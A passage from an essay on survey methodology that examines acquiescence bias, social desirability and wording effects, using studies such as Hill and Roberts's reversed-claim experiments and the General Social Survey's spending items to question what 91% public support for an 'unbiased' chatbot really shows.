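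The 1960 answers also suggest that support for democratic principles had some substance. Most voters in Ann Arbor would have let an admitted Communist speak for Communism, though presumably few of them were Communists. The highly educated were the most opposed to restricting the vote to well-informed people, although they had the least to lose from it. Random answers would not produce these patterns, and neither would dislike of Communists or self-interest alone.

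Competing values therefore explain the evidence better, at least in the cases involving unpopular groups. However, this explanation is too easy to apply after the fact, because one can always think of some value that might have outweighed the principle. It also doesn't fit everyone equally well. McClosky cites evidence that some people don't see that a principle applies to a particular case, so they can't be weighing it against other values. In the Niskanen Center's interview *Why Do Americans Accept Democratic Backsliding*, a survey researcher suggests that people depart from democratic norms through confusion or, "probably more often", because the norms conflict with their other values and priorities.

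The 1960 study suggests that 91% agreement that a chatbot should be unbiased doesn't show how much people would give up for one that is. A better test would be to ask about cases in which neutrality helps the other side, such as whether a chatbot should make the best case for a party the respondent detests. Some people would probably say no while sincerely wanting unbiased AI, just as many who believed in minority rights would have kept a Communist off the ballot. A rule that a chatbot be unbiased "regardless of topic" allows no such exceptions, and people had no occasion to mention any when they voted.

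## The same claim worded both ways: measuring the tendency to agree

Anyone who agreed with all the general statements of 1960 counted as a convinced democrat, just as a voter who clicked "Agree" out of habit in the chatbot consultation counted as a supporter of an unbiased chatbot. Researchers can measure this habit with a reversed pair, giving a statement to a random half of the sample and its opposite to the other half. If people respond only to the content, the share who agree with the statement should match the share who disagree with its opposite. If the share who agree is larger, some of them would probably have agreed with either version.

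### Fifty-three claims and their opposites

Hill and Roberts (2022), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, used this design for 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. Each survey had between 794 and 2,055 respondents, for a total of about 8,000. For example, some respondents read that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others read that he had not. They randomized the wording separately for each question, so everyone saw a mixture of original and reversed statements.

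Hill and Roberts were mainly interested in conspiracy theories and false rumours. Of the 28 survey studies of such claims they looked at, 27 used agree–disagree, yes–no or true–false questions, and none randomly reversed a statement. When hardly anyone believes a claim, a few people who agree with everything can make up most of its apparent supporters.

For 52 of the 53 questions, the original wording made the claim look more popular than the reversed wording did. Four examples from the American survey of December 2020 show how much this gap varied.

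| Claim | Agreed with the claim | Disagreed with its opposite | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64% | 22% | 42 |
| Presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat | 80% | 52% | 28 |
| Trump refused to say in a debate whether he would concede | 53% | 32% | 21 |
| Ordinary people sometimes need to be a little violent to get votes counted correctly | 24% | 12% | 12 |

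The claims about the FBI director and the debate are true, so acquiescence can make the public look well informed as well as gullible. Of the four statements, the one about accepting defeat is closest to "AI should be unbiased", since both are respectable principles that few people would openly oppose. A pollster would have reported 80% support using only the original wording and 52% using only the reverse.

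Some of the reversed claims were not exact opposites. The one about the FBI director added that he "kept to himself", and the one about the debate said that Trump promised to concede. Someone with a vague memory of 2016 could reject both versions of either claim. Hill and Roberts therefore separately analyzed the 35 questions whose two versions differed by little more than the word "not". The average gap was 8.9 points on these questions and 7.3 points on the others, so inexact opposites do not explain the general pattern, though they may still explain some of the extreme results. The only gap in the other direction, 12.5 points, was on whether American officials had planned the September 11 attacks. The reversed claim said that officials had "tried to prevent" the attacks, which people could reject without believing in a plot.

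Paying people for correct answers did not remove the bias. It was generally larger in China, reaching 43 points for the claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. Many of the questions there were about American politics, which respondents probably knew little about. This fits one of three explanations Schuman and Presser set out in 1981, that people agree as a rule of thumb when they don't know the answer. The others were that some people are agreeable by personality, and that people defer to an interviewer of higher status. Deference seems less likely to matter in an online survey, though people may still assume researchers wouldn't print a false statement.

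People were also more prone to acquiesce when a claim suited their politics. For a set of widely reported fake news stories, reversing the wording weakened the link between people's ideology and their beliefs by 45%. A person's level of acquiescence is therefore not fixed, so researchers cannot measure it with a dull statement and subtract it from that person's agreement with an attractive one.

### Paid respondents who say yes

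Hill and Roberts originally reported that people with less education were more prone to acquiescence, as most earlier researchers had found. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) traced this result to a coding error. The survey platform, Lucid, had recorded the education of 14 of the 2,055 respondents as −3105, its code for "none of the above", and Hill and Roberts had treated the code as a number on an eight-step scale. When Cruz and colleagues dropped those 14 respondents, the pattern reversed, and people with postgraduate degrees appeared to be the most prone. Hill and Roberts published a correction and called for further study.

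There were several possible reasons. People who followed the 2016 election might half remember an event and trust the researchers on its details. Highly educated people might dislike admitting ignorance. Only 32% of postgraduates' answers were "not sure", compared with about 45% of answers from people with a high school education or less. Some respondents recorded as postgraduates might also not have had postgraduate degrees.

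To find out, Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment twice in August 2025. They surveyed 2,193 people on the original platform, now owned by Cint, and 3,036 on a better panel run by Bovitz, where they could check people's stated education against Bovitz's records. The table gives the average gap between the original and reversed wordings, and how much the gap grew with each step up the education scale.

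| Survey | Average gap | Change per step of education |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid, 2020 | 14.7 points | +2.2 points |
| Lucid/Cint, 2025 | 11.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Bovitz, 2025 | 4.9 points | −0.3 points (not significant) |

The same odd result appeared again on the original platform but not on the better panel. Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and fraudulent respondents had created the link with education. People who take surveys for money may have a reason to claim unusual characteristics, and a few false claims can badly distort the results for a small group. Suppose 100 people in a sample of 1,000 really have a postgraduate degree and 5% of the other 900 pretend to. The pretenders then make up 45 of the 145 apparent postgraduates, or 31%. If they also click "true" without reading, postgraduates will seem unusually easy to persuade.

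One of the new questions makes the explanation more convincing. It concerned a rumour from the 2024 election campaign that pets were being eaten in Springfield, Ohio. Some people read that the city manager had confirmed credible reports of this, and others read that he had denied receiving any. On the original platform, the wording changed belief in the rumour by nearly 25 points among self-described postgraduates, but made no such difference among anyone else. On the better panel, it made no significant difference at any level of education. The story was recent and famous, so half-remembered details are unlikely to explain the effect. Scores on a short political knowledge test were also unrelated to acquiescence.

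Survey companies usually try to remove careless respondents with attention checks, such as a short text followed by questions about what it said. Hill and Roberts had already excluded people who failed such a check, but the odd pattern still appeared in their data. In the 2025 surveys, Cruz and colleagues kept everyone in to compare people who passed with people who failed. About 41% of respondents passed every part of the check on the original platform, compared with 66% on the better panel. Among those who passed on the original platform, the link with education was much weaker and was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The checks evidently removed some of the problem, and choosing a better panel removed more.

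Even on the better panel, the wording changed answers by about 5 points, so fraud does not fully explain acquiescence. Cruz and colleagues also found signs that the wording mattered more on that panel when people could answer "not sure". A pass button, like the one in the chatbot consultation, therefore offers little protection against habitual agreement.

That consultation also drew its participants from a paid survey supplier. Huang and colleagues attributed the off-topic statements in their pilot to confusion, but some were gibberish, including one with the phrase "a chance at the top is the second one". People typing whatever comes to mind to finish a paid task would also produce gibberish. The organisers removed invalid participants before their analysis, and they made it hard to qualify by lying because they listed the qualifying answer to each screening question among others such as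 TikTok and food. Someone clicking at random would still have had a 1 in 30 chance of getting in if each question accepted only one answer, and anyone who ticked every answer would have got in if the questions accepted several.

Software that answers surveys is harder to catch than a careless person. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that kept a made-up identity consistent and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Reversing a statement would not expose it either. A person who clicks "agree" all the way down the page can be caught because he agrees with two opposite claims, but a program that reads the questions will endorse "AI should be unbiased" and reject "AI should be biased", as a person with a considered view would. Such fake respondents would make a principle look better supported than it is. They are a smaller worry for the chatbot vote of July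 2023 than for any consultation a company runs now. The experiments by Cruz and colleagues can't show how many of the bad respondents in 2025 were programs, because a bored person and a crude program may give the same answers.

### Subtracting the people who always agree

With both versions of a statement, one can estimate how many people agree regardless of content. Let *a* be the share of respondents who always agree. (In the earlier algebra for the 91% vote, *a* was the chance that someone without a view agrees, which is a different quantity.) Everyone else answers on the content, and a share *t* of them favours the claim while the rest favour its opposite. Then

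p(claim) = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *t*

p(opposite) = *a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *t*)

Adding the two lines removes *t* and leaves 1 + *a*. Therefore

*a* = p(claim) + p(opposite) − 1

*t* = (p(claim) − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

Suppose that 95% of people in one half of a sample agree that AI should be unbiased, and 35% in the other half agree with the opposite. The two figures add up to 130%, so *a* is 0.30, and *t* is 0.65/0.70, or 0.93. For a more divisive statement, 60% might agree with the claim and 55% with its opposite, so *a* would be 0.15 and *t* would be 0.45/0.85, or 0.53.

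| Agree with claim | Agree with opposite | Always agree | Favour claim | Favour opposite | Support among those who answer on content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35% | 30% | 65% | 5% | 93% |
| 60% | 55% | 15% | 45% | 40% | 53% |

The popular principle has twice as many habitual agreers as the divisive one, but correcting for them lowers its support by only 2 points, compared with 7 for the divisive one. In general, acquiescence raises the agreement figure above *t* by *a* × (1 − *t*). If 30% of people always agree, a claim that 93% of the others favour gains 2 points, one that half of them favour gains 15, and one that only 5% favour gains 28.5. Popular statements gain little because most people already agree with them. Fringe claims gain the most, which is why acquiescence is such a serious problem for research on conspiracy theories, but for contested statements even a smaller gain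 can turn a minority into a majority. If 40% of the people who answer on content favour a rule and 20% of the whole sample always agree, the poll will show 52% support.

Acquiescence alone therefore can't explain near-unanimity. If the people who answered based on the content were evenly split, agreement could reach 95% only if 90% of the sample always agreed, and then 95% would also agree with the opposite claim. None of these experiments found anything close to that. Cruz and colleagues estimated average levels of acquiescence between 4.9% and 14.7%. At those levels, removing the people who always agree would reduce the 91% vote for an unbiased chatbot to between 89% and 91%.

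The consultation's results also limit how many voters could have agreed with every statement. Huang and colleagues report that the lowest group-aware consensus score for any statement was 0.04. That score is the product of the agreement rates in two opinion groups. If habitual agreers made up the same share of each group, they were at most 20% of voters, because 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.04. Removing 20% of voters as habitual agreers would still leave support for the unbiased chatbot at 89%. The limit applies only to people who agree with every statement, and someone who agrees with nearly all of them might still balk at the strangest one.

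When a principle is popular, acquiescence affects the percentage in favour less than it affects how much information that percentage gives about people's views. In the 95% example, only 65 people in 100 favoured the principle because of its content, and 30 would have endorsed its opposite just as readily. Hill and Roberts propose a correction that makes this loss more visible. They average the share who agree with the claim and the share who disagree with its opposite, which here gives (95% + 65%)/2, or 80%. This is lower than 93% because it in effect counts half of the habitual agreers on each side, whereas *t* excludes them. Neither figure is wrong, but a developer would learn more from seeing the three groups separately, with 65% in favour, 5% opposed and 30% agreeing with either wording.

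The formula assumes that the two halves of the sample are alike, which random assignment ensures in a large survey, and that nobody answers "don't know". If some people do, *a* is better estimated as the share who agree with the claim minus the share who disagree with its opposite, provided that the wording doesn't change how many say "don't know". For the statement about accepting a narrow defeat, that gives 80% − 52%, or 28%, though some people may simply have misread the opposite, which said that candidates "need not" accept the outcome.

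The formula also assumes that nobody rejects both versions, whether from a habit of disagreeing or because the two are not exact opposites. If a share *r* rejects both, the two agreement rates add up to 1 + *a* − *r*, and the formula underestimates *a*. This is a problem for the chatbot consultation's two opposed statements on the common good and individual liberty, because a voter who wanted the chatbot to weigh the two case by case could reject both. If half the voters had agreed with each statement, the formula would give an *a* of zero, even if 20% had agreed with both and 20% had rejected both.

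The organisers released the votes, so anyone can add up the agreement rates for this pair. Statements in the consultation received about 140 votes on average, and with that many on each statement, *a* would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Reducing it to 3 points would have required about 2,100 votes on each. Comparing the same person's answers to both statements would be a more direct test, but if participants saw a random selection of statements, only about 20 of them voted on both.

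The assumption most likely to fail for AI principles is that habitual agreers accept a claim and its opposite equally readily. Hill and Roberts describe a similar assumption in their own method as untested, and advise researchers to also report the results for each wording separately. A person who pays little attention may still react to how a statement sounds, and "AI should be biased" sounds bad. Suppose 30% of people know nothing about the subject, agree with "unbiased" because it sounds good and reject "biased" because it sounds bad. The formula would count them all as answering on content and give a value of zero for *a*. A reversed pair can show how many people agree with anything, but it can't separate people who hold a principle from people who merely like its wording.

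### Naming the options instead

Pollsters can avoid the problem by not giving people a statement to agree with. Instead of asking "Do you agree that the government regulates AI too little?", they can ask whether it regulates AI too much, too little or about the right amount. Survey researchers call this an *item-specific* question because the answers describe positions on the subject itself.

Item-specific questions also take less mental work. To answer an agree–disagree question, people must understand the statement, decide what they think about the subject and then translate the distance between the two into a degree of agreement. The last step can lose information. Someone who disagrees that chatbots are "fairly accurate" may think that they are excellent or that they are useless. In 2010, Willem Saris and colleagues compared the two formats using experiments in the European Social Survey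 that asked the same people about the same subjects both ways. They found that item-specific questions generally gave better measurements.

YouGov randomly split a British sample into thirds and gave each a different version of a question about whether the government was doing enough to help Ukraine. In the first group, asked only whether they agreed that it was not doing enough, 22% agreed. Adding the words "or disagree" made no real difference, with 24% agreeing. In the third group, which chose between "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", 17% said "too little". YouGov attributes the drop of 5 to 7 points to acquiescence. Some of the drop may instead come from adding a middle option, because a person who feels mildly that Britain could do more might agree with the statement but choose "about the right amount" when it is available.

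In a second experiment, YouGov asked whether Britain should leave the European Convention on Human Rights, a subject on which most people have no strong opinion. The experiment shows what can go wrong when each statement in a pair includes its own argument.

| Question | Leave | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: leave, to better control who enters the country | 38% | 41% |
| Agree or disagree: remain, so that everyone has legal protection of their rights | 21% | 61% |
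| Should the UK withdraw or stay? | 20% | 48% |

Treated as a reversed pair, the two statements would suggest that between 17% and 20% of people always agree. But each statement also gave people a reason to agree, so YouGov treats the experiment as a test of leading questions. When people had to *disagree* with a statement to support leaving the Convention, 21% did so, almost the same as the 20% who supported leaving in the neutral version. A principle such as "AI should be unbiased so that everyone is treated fairly" would encourage agreement in the same way, by including a reason for it.

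Polls on AI policy still often use the older agree-disagree format. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* cites an April 2025 survey by the University of Massachusetts Amherst in which 58% agreed that government should strictly regulate AI, 17% disagreed and 24% did neither. If 15% of the sample had agreed out of habit, the result without them would be 43 to 17, still a clear lead but no longer a majority of the sample. Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want AI Safeguards by a 9 to 1 Margin* reports even more lopsided results. One of its questions asked whether people agreed or disagreed that the law should require AI companies to serve the interests of their users. Mentioning both answers is fair, but the Ukraine experiment suggests it does little to reduce acquiescence.

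Item-specific questions have problems too. A poor choice of options can distort the result as much as a leading statement. People may favour whichever option comes first on a screen or last over the telephone, so pollsters have to vary the order. Hill and Roberts tried a multiple-choice format and found no evidence that it worked better than their reversed statements. They also point out that there is no perfect measure of people's beliefs to judge the formats against.

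Cruz and colleagues prefer the approach of the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. That survey shows people both versions of a claim, asks which is more likely to be true, and then asks how confident they are. Hill and Roberts agree that this should reduce acquiescence, but they found that the confidence question could still benefit from their correction. People can also still choose at random, so Cruz and colleagues recommend screening for inattentive respondents.

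For AI principles, it is hard to find a second option that anyone would choose. Hardly anyone asked "Should AI be biased or unbiased?" will pick "biased", and people with no view will find the approved answer as easily as before. A more useful question would describe a case in which both answers are respectable. For example, when the evidence supports one party's claim about immigration, should a chatbot say so, or should it set out both parties' positions without judging between them? Someone who tends to agree would have to choose between the two. But the result could not confirm the 91%, because people who chose either answer could call that chatbot unbiased.

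## Statements that sound good: Edwards's experiment and the pull of approving words

A reversed pair doesn't detect people who agree with a principle just because it sounds good. To detect them, researchers need to measure how good a statement sounds separately from how many people agree with it. The psychologist Allen Edwards did this for personality traits in 1953.

Edwards asked one group of college students to rate how desirable each trait was, and asked another group whether statements about the same traits described them. A trait's average desirability rating correlated at about 0.87 with the percentage of students who claimed it, so the ratings accounted for roughly three quarters (0.87 × 0.87) of the variation in how often students endorsed the statements. The encyclopedia entry *Social-desirability bias* credits Edwards with introducing social desirability to psychology.

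The people who rated the statements were not the people who described themselves, so nobody was trying to stay consistent with their own earlier ratings. The judges measured *item desirability*, which is how good a statement sounds, regardless of whether it is true of anyone. "I keep my promises" would get a high rating even if most people broke theirs.

The correlation is across statements, not people. It predicts that more students will say they keep their promises than that they lose their temper, but it doesn't predict which students will say either, or show that any of them were lying.

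### Who a voter might want to impress

Item desirability is easy to confuse with two habits of the people answering. Paulhus (1984), in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, tested 511 undergraduates and found that the usual questionnaires for detecting flattering answers measure both habits. *Impression management* means shaping an answer for an audience, as when a student who knows that he cheats denies it to an interviewer. *Self-deception* means giving an honest answer based on too favorable a view of oneself, as when a student denies cheating because he has persuaded himself that copying homework doesn't count.

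Paulhus also compared answers given anonymously with answers given publicly. When answers were public, scores rose the most on the scales that mainly measured impression management. He recommended that personality researchers correct for impression management but not for self-deception.

The people who voted on the chatbot's rules did so alone, with no interviewer and no replies from other participants, so impression management was probably weak. Some may still have wanted to look like good participants, since they knew that somebody would read the results. Self-deception requires a belief about oneself, and "AI should be unbiased" is a claim about a machine, but self-deception could still affect the votes indirectly. A loyal partisan may sincerely think she wants a neutral chatbot and then resent it for being neutral about her own party.

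Item desirability can lead a voter on her thirtieth statement to click "agree" just because she notices a pleasant word, even if she isn't trying to impress anyone or protect her self-image. An anonymous web vote weakens this influence less than the other two.

### Asking about AI indirectly

Researchers can test for impression management by letting people answer without revealing their own views or behavior. Recent studies have done this for AI use, which many people would rather not admit.

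Ling, Kale and Imas, in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students the same questions about themselves and about their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but the students put the figure for their peers at about 90%. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Alex Imas adds that the median answer for other students was four to five days of AI use a week, while the most common answer about oneself was zero to one day. His co-author Alex Kale told The Hechinger Report that students don't want their peers to see them as dishonest or unable to do the work.

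Shame is a plausible explanation, and the students' comments on the gap support it. But students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, in which case the 60% could be close to the truth. Something similar may be happening in a study described in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026), where people expected others to use AI communication tools more often than they would themselves. Without a record of actual use, researchers can't tell whether people understate their own use or overestimate other people's.

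Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had such records. They studied people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In July 2026 they asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 took part in a *list experiment*, in which people report how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones. Some see only harmless statements, and others see the same list with the sensitive statement added. Because the groups are random,

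share for whom the sensitive statement is true = average count with it − average count without it

If the averages were 1.34 and 1.20, for example, the share would be 14%. The actual estimate was 14.2%. Its difference from the direct question was not statistically significant, so hiding individual answers had no clear effect.

Yet Sehgal and colleagues examined the chat histories of a separate group of 408 weekly ChatGPT users and found that 68.4% had used it on at least one study. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If the same proportion of them had used it on a study, the true share of people surveyed who had done so would be at least 43% (0.63 × 0.684), three times the estimate from the list experiment.

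Forgetting may explain much of this gap. The 408 people had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each, and AI had helped with only 1% of the total. Excluding the 21 heaviest users, people who had ever used AI on a study had done so about ten times. Someone who pasted a few questions into ChatGPT two years ago could easily forget and answer no in good faith, or might not count it as help. The people who donated their histories may also have differed from the people surveyed.

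These studies bear only loosely on principles. People either used AI on coursework or they didn't, and social desirability bias makes those who did deny it because it is embarrassing. Endorsing "AI should be unbiased" embarrasses nobody, so any social pressure would have to come from fear of disagreeing. A list experiment could test for that fear by adding the principle to a list of harmless opinions. But the estimate from nearly 2,000 people had a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and with 1,000 people it would be over 6, so it would be hard to tell 91% from 85%. More importantly, indirect questions hide each person's answer but keep the attractive wording, so someone who simply likes how the statement sounds would include it in their count as readily as they would click "agree".

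A survey about disclosure, run by the AI aggregation platform Use.AI, comes closer to principles. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* reports that 54% of 7,200 adults said others should disclose their use of AI, while 46% would hide their own. The Next Web calls the result a contradiction, but the two figures add up to 100%, so it's possible that no one gave both answers. To show that people endorse a principle they wouldn't follow, we would need to know how many did.

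### Perhaps people mean it

Edwards's correlation became part of a long dispute over the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess mental health. According to *Psychology and Methodology of Response Styles*, the dispute arose from the claim that the two main dimensions in the MMPI's results could be interpreted as desirability and acquiescence, which would mean that the questionnaire measured how people answer more than what they are like.

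Block (1965) replied in *The challenge of response sets* that people may endorse good-sounding statements because the statements are true of them. Most people probably keep most of their promises and usually control their temper. If desirable traits are also common, honest answers will produce a high correlation too, so the correlation alone is no evidence of bias.

*Desirability Judgments and Self-Reports as Predictors of Social Behavior* gives Block some support. It compared how desirable people judged traits to be with how they described themselves on five personality scales. With a few striking exceptions, the two were generally unrelated, so people who admired a trait more were not more likely to claim it. But this doesn't refute Edwards, who compared statements rather than people. If nearly everyone admires honesty, their ratings of it will differ too little to predict who claims to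 be honest, even if the word's appeal raises everyone's answers.

Block's argument is even stronger for principles. A person can say that keeping promises is good and also say that they don't keep theirs, but "Would it be good for AI to be unbiased?" and "Should AI be unbiased?" are almost the same question. If researchers repeated Edwards's study with the 275 statements from the chatbot consultation, even a correlation of 0.95 would show little, because judges who rated "unbiased" highly might simply be stating the principle they hold.

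Better evidence would come from changing the words while keeping the thing they describe the same. If support then changes, people must be responding at least partly to the words.

### Welfare and assistance to the poor

The General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of Americans, has tried this on government spending since 1984. Interviewers ask whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each of a list of problems, and randomly assigned groups hear different names for the same one. Respondents aren't asked to agree with a statement, so acquiescence can't explain the differences. *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) gives these results for 2018.

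| Wording | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.9% |
| Assistance to the poor | 73.2% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| Assistance to big cities | 21.7% | 44.5% | 33.8% |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | 54.7% | 34.2% | 11.1% |
| Law enforcement | 54.0% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Halting the rising crime rate | 69.3% | 23.9% | 6.8% |

When Smith and Son ranked all spending areas by public support, assistance to the poor came second from the top and welfare second from the bottom. Because the groups were random, the gap of almost 50 points means that at least about half of Americans would have called spending too low under one name but not under the other. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time*, found that the gap averaged 43.7 points over 15 surveys between 1984 and 2004 and was never smaller than 38.

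Americans may answer differently about "welfare" and "the poor" because the two labels don't refer to quite the same thing, rather than because they have no real view on helping the poor and just react to labels. Smith, in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), found that "welfare" also made people think of waste and bureaucracy. In most years, people who opposed more spending on welfare tended to think their taxes were too high, but people who opposed more spending on the poor did not. He also tested the theory that "welfare" was a code word for race, and found that racial attitudes were related to both versions about equally. A person may consistently want more spending on the poor and less on welfare because they believe that welfare money never reaches the poor.

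Approving words don't always raise support. "Improving and protecting the environment" drew about a point less support on average than "the environment". "Improving the nation's education system" drew 4 points less on average than "education" (Smith's text gives the opposite direction, but his figures for every year show less support for the longer wording). People presumably take it for granted that money for schools is meant to improve them.

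In 2024, YouGov tested "government welfare" against "government assistance" on random halves of a sample of about 1,100 Americans and found no significant difference. A gap similar to the one in the General Social Survey would have been obvious in a sample of that size. A likelier explanation than "welfare" losing its bad reputation since 2018, though that could have happened, is that both versions in YouGov's *Government Welfare* (2024) named the recipients, such as immigrants or people who are homeless, so respondents didn't have to infer them from the label. Answers varied greatly by recipient, with only 22% saying that immigrants received too little, compared with 60% for people who are homeless.

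A label seems to matter most when people have nothing else to judge by, as with "AI should be unbiased", which doesn't mention any topic, user or answer. Smith cites earlier research in which people understood "big government" in four main ways and "confidence" in another four, and "unbiased" is no more precise than either term.

### "Unbiased" without the approving word

A survey question can leave out the label "unbiased" and instead describe what a chatbot would do when a user asks a disputed political question, such as whether voters should have to show photo ID. People could reasonably disagree about whether each of the following behaviours is biased.

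| What the chatbot does | Why it might seem unbiased | Why it might seem biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the arguments for and against at equal length, without saying which are stronger | It takes no side | It makes a weak argument look as good as a strong one |
| Says which factual claims the research supports, even if most of them come from one party | It holds everyone to the same standard of evidence | It helps one party, and somebody had to choose the research |
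| Does not discuss the question, and suggests where to read about it | It can't push the user either way | It withholds information, which may suit whoever likes the current law |

"AI should be unbiased" has no opponents because people call a leaning a bias when they consider it unfair. Nobody calls a judge biased for ruling in favour of whoever has the better case. The principle therefore means something like "AI should not lean where it ought not to lean". To disagree, a person would have to want AI to do something they consider wrong.

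The descriptions in the table contain no words of approval or disapproval, so each behaviour has opponents. For example, a person who thinks universities are politically slanted may endorse the principle but object to a chatbot that reports academic research. Refusals by the model trained on the public's rules are closest to the last behaviour in the table, which a voter who had imagined balanced arguments might well oppose.

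The abstract statement still tells a developer something. Whichever behaviour people prefer, hardly any would accept a chatbot that hid bad news about its owner or praised a candidate because his campaign had paid for it. A developer can probably read the 91% as opposition to that kind of secret favouritism. But under the merged rule, which calls for a response "as unbiased and objective as possible", the grader has to decide much more than whether a response shows secret favouritism.

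Neutral descriptions are hard to write. "The research supports" sounds respectable, and "does not discuss the question" sounds unhelpful. Asking judges to rate how good each description sounds would run into Block's objection again, because their ratings would partly reflect what they want from a chatbot. It would be more practical to write each description in two ways and give each version to a random half of the sample, as the General Social Survey does. For instance, one half could read that the chatbot "gives both sides equal space" and the other that it "gives both sides equal space and won't say which is right". If support is 50% for one version and 47% for the other, people are mostly judging the behaviour. If support for the other version is only 20%, it depends too much on the wording for the description to serve as a rule.

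## Principles rated one by one and principles made to compete

Rewording a description can show whether people are judging a behaviour or its label, but not how much the behaviour matters to them compared with other things they want. To measure that, researchers have to make principles compete. Developers often face such conflicts. For instance, to check whether a hiring program discriminates by ethnicity, a company needs to record applicants' ethnicity, which takes away some of their privacy. Most surveys on AI principles avoid these conflicts by asking about each principle separately.

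### Everything is important

The University of Queensland and KPMG's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises a survey of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. It reports that 97% "view these principles and the practices that underpin them as important for trust", referring to the principles of "trustworthy AI". Lists of these principles usually include privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. The summary does not give the answer options. If they ran from "not at all important" to "extremely important", the 97% could include many people who chose "slightly important".

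If 97% of people rate privacy as important and 97% rate accuracy as important, at least 94% rate both as important. Even if all of them chose "extremely", their answers wouldn't show which one they would give up when the two conflict.

The next edition was much larger, surveying over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). It asked a slightly more demanding question, whether people would be "more willing to trust an AI system" under eight conditions (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Agreement was 86% for a right to opt out of having one's data used, between 82% and 84% for six other conditions, such as monitoring the system's accuracy and letting humans override it, and 74% for assurance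 by an independent third party.

In the original 17 countries, 72% agreed with statements of this kind in 2022, compared with the 97% who rated principles and practices as important. The two sets of statements were not identical, but the gap suggests that many people call a practice important for trust without expecting it to change their own trust. Agreement had risen to 80% by 2024, which Gillespie and colleagues link to growing concern about the risks of AI.

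When asked who should regulate AI, a majority also agreed with every option. International law had 76% agreement, joint regulation by industry and government 71%, government or existing regulators 69%, industry itself 65%, and a dedicated independent regulator 64%. These add up to 345%, so the average person endorsed about three and a half of the five. Gillespie and colleagues infer that the public expects regulation at several levels, which is possible, since an international treaty does not rule out a national agency. But at least 29% of people (65 + 64 − 100) endorsed both industry regulation and a dedicated independent regulator, and their answers would not help a government choose between the two.

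Some of this agreement probably did not reflect considered opinions. In the survey, 83% of people were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country, yet on average 43% agreed with four statements that existing laws and safeguards were adequate. At least 26% (43 + 83 − 100) must therefore have approved of rules they had never heard of, much like those who gave opinions on invented laws. They may have been thinking of privacy law, or expressing general confidence in their government. In the United Arab Emirates, 57% agreed that AI regulation was needed, and a majority also agreed that there was too much of it. A person can consistently want some regulation but less than there is now, though a habit of agreeing would produce the same results.

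An older example comes from a 2018 wording experiment with 2,000 Americans, in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe measured agreement with the statement that AI and robots should be carefully managed. The Centre for the Governance of AI compares the American result with those of a European Union survey. In the United States 82% agreed, compared with 88% in the EU, where agreement ranged from 75% in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands. The gap between the US and the EU arises because 12% of Americans answered "don't know", compared with 5% of Europeans. Among people who took a side, 93% agreed in both places.

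Zhang and Dafoe also had each person rate five of 13 problems that AI might cause, such as hiring bias, surveillance and cyber attacks. On an importance scale with a maximum of 3, the averages ranged only from 2.47 for the failure of critical AI systems to 2.62 for data privacy. When the same people estimated how likely each problem was to affect many Americans, the averages ranged from 55% to 69%, which is almost three times as wide a spread as a share of the scale. People distinguished between the problems much less when rating their importance than when estimating their likelihood.

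Importance ratings bunch at the top partly because a respondent who calls privacy "very important" can say the same of accuracy. Ratings also make satisficing easy, because the quickest way to complete a list of worthy items is to give them all the same rating. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin compared rating with ranking in 1988 and argued that rating lets people avoid the choices between values that ranking requires.

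Ranking has drawbacks too. It takes more effort, forces an order on people who care about two things equally or about neither, and hides how strongly people feel. When 31% of Americans picked being unbiased as the most important quality for government AI in the 2023 Verasight poll, the other 69% might have considered it a close second or not worth having.

### Eight systems for catching tax fraud

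A *conjoint experiment* falls between the two. People judge whole packages, and researchers estimate statistically how much each part contributed to the judgment. *AI-Ethics by Design* (Kieslich, Keller and Starke, 2021) used one to study AI systems for detecting tax fraud, which the German state of Hesse and several European countries already had.

In March 2021, German internet users rated eight hypothetical systems, shown in random order, from 1 ("do not like the presented system at all") to 7 ("really like"). Each system had a card listing seven principles, with a green tick for each one it satisfied and a red cross for each one it failed.

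The wording was more concrete than in most surveys. Fairness meant that the system did not systematically disadvantage any group, and accountability meant that the tax authority took full responsibility for damage from false accusations. The other principles were explaining decisions, protecting the system against hackers, making almost no errors, using only necessary data, and "no human supervision". Ethics guidelines usually recommend the opposite of the last principle, but Kieslich and colleagues included it because some people might prefer to keep biased or corrupt officials out of tax investigations.

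For each person and principle, they calculated a *part-worth*, the number of points by which the principle raised that person's rating. Each principle had a tick on four cards and a cross on the other four, so

part-worth = average rating of the four systems with the principle − average rating of the four without it

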